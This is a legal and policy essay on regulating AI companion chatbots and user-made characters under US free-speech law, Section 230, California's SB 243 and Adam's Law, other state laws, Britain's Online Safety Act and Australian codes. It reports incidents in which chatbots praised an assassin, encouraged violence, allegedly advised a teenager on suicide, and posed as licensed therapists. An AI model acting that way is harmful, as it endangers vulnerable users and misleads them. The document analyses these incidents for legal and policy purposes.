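The state could try to defend its law as a ban on incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had threatened "revengeance" at a rally. It held that a government may punish people for advocating violence only if they aim to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The boyfriend version of Dylan Klebold does not advocate violence. The Luigi Mangione character did when it said "We should, but not yet" about attacking insurance executives, though "not yet" is not a call for imminent action. In *Hess v. Indiana*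 (1973), the Court threw out the conviction of a protester who had said the crowd would take the street "later".

A character that told an armed user to go into his school now would come much closer to incitement, but prosecutors would still need to identify someone who intended an attack. The company presumably did not, and the law has no settled way to assign intent to a model. Prosecutors would have a better case against a creator who had instructed the character to urge users to kill.

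In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. A character that gave practical help, such as explaining how to carry out a shooting, might lead to a similar lawsuit, but a romantic character would not.

A law limited to children would face the precedent of *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books do, and that America has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. California therefore had to prove that the games caused harm, and studies showing a small correlation with aggression were not enough. A state that banned killer characters would have even less evidence, since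 nobody has measured how such characters affect violence.

Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown* but not the reasoning, mentioned games in which players re-enacted the Columbine massacre. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that "disgust is not a valid basis for restricting expression". Many people would object to a Klebold boyfriend character out of similar disgust.

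The word "glorify" is also a problem because the law would allow criticism of Klebold but forbid admiration. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that target a viewpoint. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against symbols such as burning crosses for this reason, even though the state courts had limited it to fighting words, which governments can normally punish. A ban on glorifying killers would also raise the question of which killers it covers. Some Americans admire John Brown, who killed people in his fight against slavery, and a prosecutor should not decide whether a chatbot may agree with them.

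Banning every character of a killer, whatever its tone, would avoid the viewpoint problem but would still restrict speech based on its subject. In *Simon & Schuster v. Crime Victims Board* (1991), the Court struck down New York's "Son of Sam" law, which took criminals' earnings from books about their crimes and held the money for victims. The law had a legitimate aim but was so broad that it would have covered *The Autobiography of Malcolm X*.

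### Laws with a better chance

A law protecting minors is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it restricts sexual material, or open-ended chat in general, rather than violent ideas. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the ruling on the Texas law, the Supreme Court held that states may keep sexual material from children even if adults have to prove their age. That reasoning supports a ban on sexual role-play with 14-year-olds, whatever character the chatbot plays. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would have barred AI companions for minors regardless of subject.

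Laws that limit children's access to whole services have had mixed results in court. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's law restricting minors on social media, a decision that Techdirt, a blog critical of such laws, blamed on "moral panic". In February a federal judge had temporarily blocked Virginia's one-hour default limit for under-16s (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). The judge thought the challengers were likely to win on First Amendment grounds but did not issue a final ruling.

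Design duties have a good chance of surviving a free speech challenge if a company can meet them without favouring any opinion. A state could require an age check, a report button with a deadline, or an honest answer when a user asks whether a character is human. These rules would affect admiring and critical characters equally. But a duty to "design characters so that they do not glorify violence" would in effect ban glorifying violence, and a judge would probably treat it as a ban.

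A neutral likeness law would forbid certain uses of a real person's identity without consent, whatever the character says about them. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted that a state can protect such interests and let a human cannonball sue a television station for broadcasting his whole act. In 2013 a federal appeals court let college football players sue over realistic copies of themselves in a video game. But in 2018 a California court rejected Olivia de Havilland's lawsuit over a television drama that portrayed her without permission. A companion character resembles both the game and the drama in some ways, so the result would depend on how much the creator and the model add to the person's identity.

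A likeness law needs exceptions for satire, history and news. FIRE notes that a judge blocked California's 2024 law on deceptive AI deepfakes of election candidates because it likely violated the First Amendment. Broad wording is also a risk. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, and Techdirt called the law "ridiculously overbroad" even though it deplored the apps. A likeness law would be safest from legal challenge when applied to characters that strangers might mistake for the real person, or that put a private person into sexual scenes. It would do little to prevent the glorification of killers, since the killer or his heirs would hold the right to his likeness.

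### Why a platform can refuse

The First Amendment limits governments, not private companies, so Character.AI could delete every character of Adam Lanza without violating the creators' constitutional rights. Section 230 also protects a company that removes material in good faith because it finds it excessively violent or otherwise objectionable.

The Constitution also protects the company's choice of which characters to host. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. In that case, the Supreme Court treated a company's selection of other people's posts as expression. In June 2026, the Florida judge still hearing the case again found that the First Amendment protects moderation, though he let the case go to trial, Techdirt reported. A state therefore could not easily force Character.AI to host a Lanza character either.

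This freedom lets JanitorAI ban all true crime, which no American legislature could do. Officials can urge companies to adopt such rules, but the Supreme Court unanimously held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not use their power over companies to punish or suppress speech indirectly. An attorney general could therefore ask Character.AI to remove the shooter characters but could not threaten it with an unrelated investigation if it refused.

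### Section 230 and three authors

Section 230 covers only information from "another information content provider", and a content provider is anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. For a companion character, whether Section 230 applies therefore depends on who wrote the words at issue.

**The user** writes the description and usually the opening message. If Ellen Marsh's admirer writes on the character's public page that Marsh steals from her patients, she can sue him for defamation, but Section 230 normally protects the platform. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but courts disagree about whether it covers the state right of publicity. The federal appeals court in California decided in 2007 that it does not, and the one in Philadelphia decided in 2021 that it does. A celebrity might therefore be able to sue the platform over a user-made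 character in Pennsylvania but not in California.

Platforms' liability for their recommendations is also disputed. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old as the company's own speech. On that view, Character.AI could have been responsible for recommending a Harris character on its homepage, even though a user made the character.

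**The model** writes the replies, and the platform's protection for them is much weaker. If the Marsh character invents an affair with a patient, the company's own software wrote that sentence, though Marsh would still have to show that readers took it as fact. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, says it does not cover AI output, according to Elizabeth Nolan Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. GZERO Media reported that Jess Miers, then a lawyer for a technology trade group, argued the opposite because the output depends on the user's instructions. Her argument works when a user asks a model to repeat a sentence, but not when a creator types "vain, regrets leaving me" and the model writes months of dialogue.

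The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), which Goldman describes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). Investors said that fraudsters had used Meta's AI tool to write advertisements for a share scam. A federal judge in California refused to apply Section 230 at that stage of the case because, although the fraudsters supplied the idea, the new language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, the same judge applied Section 230 to claims by people whom fraudsters had falsely shown endorsing investments, because they complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudsters' own advertisements.

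The judge in *Bouck* also wrote that Meta had chosen to have software review the advertisements instead of a person, and could not use that choice to plead ignorance. But he held that the ban on scams in Meta's terms of service was not a promise to keep them off the site, so a platform's rule against impersonation probably isn't a promise to prevent it either.

In June he dismissed *Bouck* on other grounds, ruling that federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims if Meta had helped make false statements about shares. A company without Section 230 protection loses a defence, but the person suing still needs a valid claim.

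An employee who makes a character as part of her job acts for the company, so there is no "other" provider. Meta described its product leader's Taylor Swift characters as product testing, which makes Section 230 a poor defence for both the descriptions and the replies. This would be less clear if she had made them at home as a hobby, on an ordinary account.

### Rulings and bills since the settlement

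Jonathan Blavin, whose firm represented Character Technologies against Garcia, argues in a co-written article that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in cases where AI tools allegedly helped create unlawful material (summarised in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026). According to Techdirt, a German court reached a similar result under German law in 2026, when it treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own words.

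Massachusetts's highest court has let claims over Instagram's design go ahead despite Section 230, though many other courts disagree, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta has asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn a verdict that it harmed a young woman's mental health, arguing that she was addicted to other people's posts, not to the platform. Character.AI would struggle to make that argument because its own model generates its characters' messages.

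In August 2026 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will face long and costly lawsuits before they can get a case dismissed. This is a serious concern for a small site that only hosts character cards, because legal fees could close it even if it would have won. On the other side, early appeals can delay a bereaved family's case for years, and a company can still raise Section 230 after judgment.

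Congress has not settled the question. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court for defective design. The act would give a family like Setzer's a clearer claim, but a court would still have to decide whether a character's words can count as a defect.

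## California's companion chatbot law and the state laws that followed

While judges were working out how free speech law applies to chatbots, state legislatures began to regulate companion platforms. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one of the first such laws, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects users who might mistake a chatbot for a human or who talk about suicide. It gives no rights to the people that characters imitate, and it does not restrict characters based on killers.

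Megan Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote it. Garcia had found characters of her dead son on Character.AI that March, but the law would not have required the company to remove them.

### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The bill places duties on the "operator", which is anyone who makes a platform for such chatbots available to a user in California. JanitorAI is probably still the operator when a user connects an outside model. When someone downloads a character card from Chub AI and runs it at home, there is probably no operator.

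The law exempts customer service bots and simple voice assistants. It also exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex.

If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is artificial. The operator may not let its chatbots talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. It must publish that protocol and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

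An operator has three more duties when it knows a user is a minor. It must tell the minor that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours, it must remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. This last duty may not cover a sexual scene written only in text.

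From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on crisis referrals and suicide protocols. The reports will not cover how many characters of dead teenagers a platform hosts or how many complaints it receives.

Anyone who suffers an actual injury because of a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. This right is not limited to users, so a bereaved father could in principle sue, but only if the operator had broken one of these duties and the violation had injured him.

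### A romantic school shooter and a cloned teenager

SB 243 would require a notice on the boyfriend version of Dylan Klebold only if users might think a human is typing, regardless of whether they believe it is Klebold. The self-harm protocol has more effect, because Klebold killed himself after the massacre, and a character that described his suicide longingly would be producing the kind of content the protocol is meant to prevent. But the protocol covers only users who might harm themselves, so SB 243 would not require any response if a user typed "I want to kill my classmates", as Futurism's reporter did to an Eric Harris character. A 14-year-old would get reminders that the boyfriend was artificial, but the law would allow the cuddling to continue.

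The notice that a chatbot is AI matters more for a clone of Sewell Setzer, because people could mistake a cloned voice on a call for a human one. The protocol on suicidal content might also apply to the reply his mother's lawyer recalled, in which the character said it could help more people "in this consciousness". A vulnerable teenager could take that as a reason to die. A character of Jennifer Crecente that chatted about video games would not raise that concern.

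SB 243 does not require the platform to remove either character, and it gives relatives no way to request removal. It leaves other laws in force, so a family could still use a state digital replica law where one applies.

### How SB 1119 became Adam's Law

CalMatters (2025) reported that a technology trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, came to support SB 243 after it was amended, while child safety advocates grew dissatisfied with it. The advocates had more to gain from AB 1064, which would have banned offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging violence, self-harm or sexual conduct. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. His fear was reasonable, because hardly any company could show that its model would never encourage such behavior.

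In early 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, then halted it after other child safety groups objected. Legislators put much of the measure's framework into two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119. The Assembly passed AB 2023 in May, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026). The bill stopped in the Senate on 30 August, when Padilla had it moved to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026).

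The shared proposals passed in his own bill, SB 1119. The Senate approved it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed it on 10 September along with 12 other bills to protect children online. The bill is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly advised him on how to do it.

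Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties start that July. Operators must find out each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. Websites will need another method, and the state's draft rules accept face scans and government ID but not a birth date the user types in.

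### Covered harm

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risk of "covered harm" to them and take reasonable steps to reduce it. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists four kinds of covered harm: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological harm to a reasonable child, a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy, and unlawful discrimination.

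The harm must result from "the child's use of a companion chatbot". The June version referred to harm from anyone's use of a chatbot, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final wording more clearly excludes a girl who never uses the platform but whose classmates have made a character of her. Both versions excluded adults such as Ellen Marsh, because the operator only has to assess risks to children.

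One risk assessment can cover a "comparable set" of chatbots. A platform with millions of user-made characters could argue that they are comparable because they all run on the same model. It could then assess them together and might never look at the Klebold character.

### Who opposed the bill

*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to the Assembly committee, a coalition of trade associations led by CalChamber thought that "harm to a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in maturity and resilience. The coalition also objected to the cost of audits and to penalties for each missed notice. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that audits and yearly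 risk assessments would cost small companies disproportionately more.

TechNet, another trade group, pointed out that SB 243 had barely taken effect, so nobody could yet tell whether it worked. TechNet also objected that the time limits would apply to a 17-year-old using a general-purpose assistant for homework. That objection is fair because the definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include ChatGPT.

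The opponents won several changes. The June version required independent audits every year and allowed punitive damages. The final law requires the first audit by 2029 and then one every two years, and it does not allow punitive damages. It also exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032, which almost certainly covers Character.AI, JanitorAI and the other specialised companion platforms. The attorney general will receive summaries, and can demand a full report only for cause. The final law also omits a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, which was in an earlier version, according to CalMatters (2026).

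The final law also gave child safety groups a restriction on romance, which the June version had not mentioned. Some of the groups had asked for a clear ban on simulated intimacy with children.

Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations, and that Anthropic avoided having to follow the law because the company does not allow users under 18. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

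### The same two characters under Adam's Law

On a platform that admits children, Adam's Law would restrict what the Klebold character could say to them. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or encouraging a child to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others. The Harris character that offered anger management might also break the rule against trying to treat a child's mental health. The law would still allow a Klebold character that was merely friendly and talked fondly about shooting games.

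The Setzer clone could not tell a child that it was conscious or had feelings, so it almost certainly could not say that it missed its family, but it could still use Setzer's name and photograph.

The law limits daily use to two hours and turns off push notifications unless a parent changes the settings. These defaults would probably not have stopped the message about the Belgrade school shooting that Character.AI sent to a 14-year-old's account, because the message came by email.

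Only one clause directly addresses the misuse of a real person's likeness. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from showing a child user sexual material that depicts "the child or another individual", including a sexual deepfake. Any child harmed by a violation can sue, but an adult can't. If a 15-year-old used a companion to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate, the classmate could apparently sue for serious emotional distress. If a chatbot showed a child a sexual deepfake of Taylor Swift, a public prosecutor could seek up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if the violation was intentional, but Swift would have to rely on another law.

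Read literally, Adam's Law would also leave children with less protection in the first half of 2027, because it deletes SB 243's duties towards minors on 1 January but its own protections start on 1 July. Between those dates, neither law would require break reminders or measures against sexual images, though the notice and suicide protocol for all users would remain.

The Assembly committee defended the restrictions by saying they cover "abhorrent content" that an adult would probably be legally liable for saying to a child. That is true of sexual solicitation but not of excessive praise, which the law also restricts. The rule on violence is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on glorifying killers, because it applies to what a chatbot urges a child to do and does not restrict violent stories.

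### Other states

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. It names eleven, including California and New York, whose first laws date from 2025. All require reminders that the chatbot is AI and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They differ on how often the reminders must appear.

| States | Reminders that the chatbot is AI |
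|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours for all users |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | Every three hours for minors |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors |

Most of these laws also restrict sexual content, romance and emotional manipulation in chats with minors. Several apply only to chatbots that ask personal or emotional questions unprompted. A mass-killer character that only answered questions might fall outside those laws, though a romantic one would usually ask how the user was feeling.

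Connecticut's and Rhode Island's laws are the most relevant to violence because their crisis protocols also cover users who talk about harming others or about imminent violence. In those states, telling a Harris character "I want to kill my classmates" should trigger a response. But the duty depends on what the user says, so it would not apply when a character praises Harris to someone who has made no threat.

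The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) tracked 98 chatbot bills in 34 states that March and found six recurring themes: transparency, age checks, content safety, professional licensing, data protection and enforcement. Protecting a person's likeness was not among them. A summary of themes could miss an unusual clause in a single law, but clearly few legislators saw these bills as a way to protect people from imitation.

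State attorneys general had similar priorities. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies, including the one that runs Character.AI. One of their examples was a chatbot that supported shooting up a factory, much as the Patrick Mahomes character did in the ParentsTogether test. The Assembly committee lists the letter's 16 requests, none of which is about using real people's names or faces.

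More laws may follow. By mid-2026, Hawaii's legislature had sent a bill to the governor, and New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that drew on California's vetoed AB 1064. Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed HB 2311, which the Future of Privacy Forum lists among the bills with parental consent or monitoring tools.

### Characters that claim a licence

Legislators have paid much more attention to chatbots that pose as doctors and therapists. Illinois and Nevada passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems from using terms that imply a licensed human is providing health advice. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce it against the companies that develop or deploy these systems. In 2026 Pennsylvania took action over a character that posed as a doctor.

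It is easier to judge whether a chatbot has falsely claimed a licence than whether it has misused a person's likeness. States keep registers of licensed doctors, and a chatbot cannot be on one, so its claim to be licensed is always false. Nobody has to decide whether the character resembles a particular person, whether that person or their heirs consented, or whether the portrayal is satire. States also have existing boards whose job is to stop unqualified people from practising.

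Fiction is still somewhat difficult to regulate, because a doctor in a hospital drama has to be able to call herself a doctor, and an obviously comic doctor will mislead nobody. A sensible regulator would focus on characters that give users advice about their own health or insist that their credentials are real. Sewell Setzer's "licensed CBT therapist" would be a good candidate for that scrutiny.

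These laws do not cover the Ellen Marsh character's use of a real dentist's name and face by itself. California's dental board could act to protect patients if the character told users that it was a licensed dentist and advised them about a painful tooth. The board would have no reason to intervene if the character only apologised for rejecting its creator.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

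The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would bar minors from chatbots designed or marketed to simulate companionship. As introduced, it would also punish companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that encourage suicide or imminent violence, and stop chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals. It has no rule on imitating real people. House members added the SAFE Bots Act, which would set requirements for chatbots that talk to minors, to a wider children's bill, the KIDS Act. The Future of Privacy Forum described both as proposals in March 2026, and neither appears to have become law since.

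Congress has also considered blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft legislation to override them, except for child safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it supported a single national approach, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed state AI laws. A year later the company supported Adam's Law. Forlini describes this as a reversal, though a company can reasonably prefer one national law and still try to shape the state laws it will have to follow.

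The exception for child safety gives states a reason to focus chatbot laws on minors. A law that let Ellen Marsh or a murdered woman's family demand the removal of a character would be harder to fit into that exception.

### What an age ban leaves unsolved

An effective age ban would keep a lonely 14-year-old from falling in love with a Klebold character. It might also prevent some impersonation, since all four Setzer characters that Futurism counted came from accounts listed as belonging to minors. But a ban on chatting would not necessarily stop minors from creating characters, and adults could still make and use them. Character.AI still had characters based on killers in March 2026, after its own age ban.

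Platforms will soon have to find out how old their users are, but age checks would not help Drew Crecente or Ellen Marsh, who can be harmed by a platform without using it. California's chatbot laws do not require platforms to ask whether the woman in an uploaded photograph agreed to become a character.

Adam's Law could leave relatives with fewer ways to complain. Only platforms that admit children must let outsiders report incidents that involve a risk to a child. If Character.AI's age limit covers every companion chatbot on its service, the law would require little of the company beyond age checks and a public explanation of them. The attorney general must open a separate complaints system by 2028, which could accept a wider range of complaints about companion chatbots, but the law does not require platforms to remove anything in response.

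A state could fix much of this by requiring every companion platform, whatever its users' ages, to respond by a deadline to complaints from people who appear as characters, or from their next of kin if they have died. Survivors of an attack would need a separate way to report a character based on the killer. A law requiring platforms to answer survivors' complaints would be more likely to be upheld in court than one requiring them to remove the character.

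## Platform duties in Britain, Australia and China

In Britain, Australia and China, a regulator can make a companion platform change how it works without a family having to sue. British and Australian rules mostly protect the people who use a platform. Chinese rules also protect the people whom characters portray, but they restrict political speech too.

### Ofcom's letter on user-made chatbots

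Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on "user-to-user" services, where users can come across what others have posted. Parliament wrote it mainly with social media in mind. In November 2024, the week after the Telegraph found the Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey characters, Ofcom said in an open letter that the Act also covers platforms where users publish chatbots for others to talk to. Ofcom treats any text, image or video from such a chatbot as "user-generated content", even though the platform's model produces it.

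*Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Winston Taylor, cites the clause that supports this reading. Under the clause, content counts as a user's if it comes from an automated tool that the user has applied. Someone who writes and publishes a character description has applied the tool, and anyone who chats with the character is the other user.

The Act's safety duties do not cover the output of accounts that the platform controls. The Taylor Swift characters that a Meta manager made for product testing might therefore have been exempt, even though the duties would have applied to identical characters made by a fan.

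Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove such content quickly once they find it. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that platforms must act proactively against "priority offences", which include terrorism and child sexual abuse. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some lawful material, such as bullying, content that encourages suicide, and content that depicts or encourages serious violence. Ofcom also expects platforms to name a person accountable for compliance and to have a complaints process that people can easily find.

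The duties towards children probably apply to Character.AI even after its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, because teenagers could still read characters' pages and opening messages.

### A Molly Russell character under the Act

Encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales. If a Molly Russell character told users that dying had brought her peace and would do the same for them, the platform might have to remove it as illegal, and would at least have to keep it away from children. If the character only talked about school and music, it would probably be lawful, even if it upset her family.

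Content is illegal under the Act only if it amounts to a crime, and Britain has no general crime of impersonation. Harassment requires repeated conduct, and the offence of sending false messages requires intent to cause harm. A stranger who made one character as a tribute would probably have committed neither offence, but someone who made several characters of Brianna Ghey's mother and kept sending her the links might well have committed harassment.

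The Act's list of material harmful to children includes abuse that targets people for being transgender, as Brianna was. A platform would have to protect children from a character that mocked her for this, but could leave it up for adults.

An earlier version of the bill would have made the largest platforms address material that was legal but harmful to adults. The government dropped that part in 2022 after critics called it a threat to free speech. The Act instead requires the largest services to enforce their own terms consistently. This duty would help Molly's family most, since Character.AI's terms already banned the character. But it applies only to services with at least seven million British users, and most companion platforms are probably too small. Her father could complain to Ofcom, which cannot resolve individual complaints but can use them as evidence about a company.

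### A school shooter under the Act

Britain restricts some glorification of terrorism that American courts would protect. The Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that glorifies terrorism in a way that people would understand as a call to copy it, if the publisher intends to encourage terrorism or is reckless about doing so. Dylann Roof murdered Black worshippers hoping to start a race war, so a character that presented his attack as an example to follow could be illegal whatever the user's age.

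The boyfriend version of Dylan Klebold probably isn't terrorism content, because terrorism has to serve a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and Columbine doesn't clearly fit. The character also doesn't suggest that anyone should copy the massacre. For the same reason, it probably doesn't count as encouraging serious violence, so even the rules for children might not cover it. Those rules also have a category for other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children, but that risk would be hard to establish because nobody has measured how these characters affect the teenagers who use them. The rules more clearly cover a scenario that graphically describes children being shot, and the platform would have to protect children from it.

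Winston Taylor raises a problem with identifying illegal content that also applies to the Roof character: a platform must have reasonable grounds to infer every element of the crime, including the required state of mind. Under the Act, a bot's output can amount to an offence, but it is unsettled whose state of mind counts. A moderator can infer intention if the creator wrote "tell users to do what Dylann did" in the character's description, but has much less evidence if the creator wrote only that he is shy and likes history, and the model produced the praise on its own.

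### Chatbots outside the British Act

In November 2025, Ofcom's Mark Bunting said that the regulator was dealing with chatbots "case by case" (Figueiredo, 2025, *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*). The next month, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explained that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

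Winston Taylor gives Replika as an example of a service whose users do not encounter each other's content. Replika hosted Sarai, the companion that told Jaswant Singh Chail it was impressed that he was an assassin. The duties probably also do not cover a Character.AI character that only its creator can use, though they do cover the platform.

Ofcom has been able to act against one companion service over pornography. In January 2026 it began investigating whether Novi, which had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain, had good enough age checks to keep children away from pornography, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

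The government had told Parliament in December 2025 that it was looking at how the Act applied to chatbots. The matter became more urgent when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal by generating sexualised images of women and children on X for weeks. Ofcom investigated X but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, as DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges. In February 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to close the loophole.

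RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that on 18 March the House of Lords, Parliament's upper house, voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers do so by regulation.

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use that power, but ruled out debate on whether to use it. The consultation proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). It closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Companies that fail to meet the new duties could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide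 revenue, whichever is greater.

The proposal covers only illegal content. A private chatbot that urged a user to kill himself would probably be covered, but a private clone of Molly Russell that talked about school would not. That limit is reasonable as far as her family is concerned, because they are unlikely to see a private chat. It is harder to justify for children, because a violent companion that nobody else uses can affect a 14-year-old as badly as one that is publicly available.

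### British objections

MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) reproduces a joint statement in which 31 organisations and individuals objected that the government's approach left out harms beyond illegal content. They backed the criminal offence drafted by Baroness Kidron, a children's rights campaigner in the Lords. But a criminal offence needs an exact definition of the forbidden output, and a company cannot predict everything its model will write. A regulator can instead ask whether the company took sensible precautions.

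Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks chatbots would need tailored rules, which would further complicate an Act he considers too prescriptive already. The added complexity would matter most for small platforms, which would have to work out whether each feature brings them within the law.

The Act also gives platforms a reason to remove too much. A moderator who needs only "reasonable grounds" to infer a crime will sometimes delete a lawful character, such as a historical portrayal of an IRA bomber who defends what he did. The government replies that the Act also requires platforms to have regard to free expression. That duty offers limited protection, because Ofcom can fine a company for leaving illegal material up, while a creator whose character is removed has little recourse beyond the platform's own complaints process.

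The Act's effectiveness is also in doubt. At a hearing on 3 November 2026, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties towards children began. That finding concerns online services generally. Ofcom began separate research on chatbots in 2026, and in November it published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

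### Australia's codes on violent material

In Australia, the technology industry drafts codes of practice, which become enforceable once the eSafety Commissioner judges them good enough and registers them. A company that ignores a direction to comply with a code can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

The codes fall into two groups. The older codes, along with related standards written by eSafety, cover unlawful material, including child abuse material, material that promotes terrorism, and "extreme crime and violence material". The newer codes took effect in March 2026 and protect children from material that adults are allowed to see. Six of them apply to a range of services, including app stores and companion chatbots, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. A briefing in eSafety's *LOG 152 Document Set* (2026), prepared for a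 meeting with Character.AI, lists "high-impact violence" among the material that children should not see.

Unlike the British Act, the codes apply to companions whose users cannot share characters, such as Nomi. A company can comply with the rules on sexual material by stopping its service from generating such material or by checking users' ages.

Australia defines these kinds of material using the same classification scheme it applies to films and games. Classifiers consider how strong the violence is and whether the context justifies it. A Klebold character who cuddles the user would therefore raise little concern, while a role-play that dwelt on the killing of pupils might be unsuitable for children. Australian law treats praise of a terrorist act as advocating terrorism only if there is a substantial risk that it could lead someone to commit one. A character of Brenton Tarrant, the Australian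 who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, could meet that test if it called him a hero and urged others to finish his work. As in Britain, the law allows more freedom to praise a killer who had no ideological cause than one who did.

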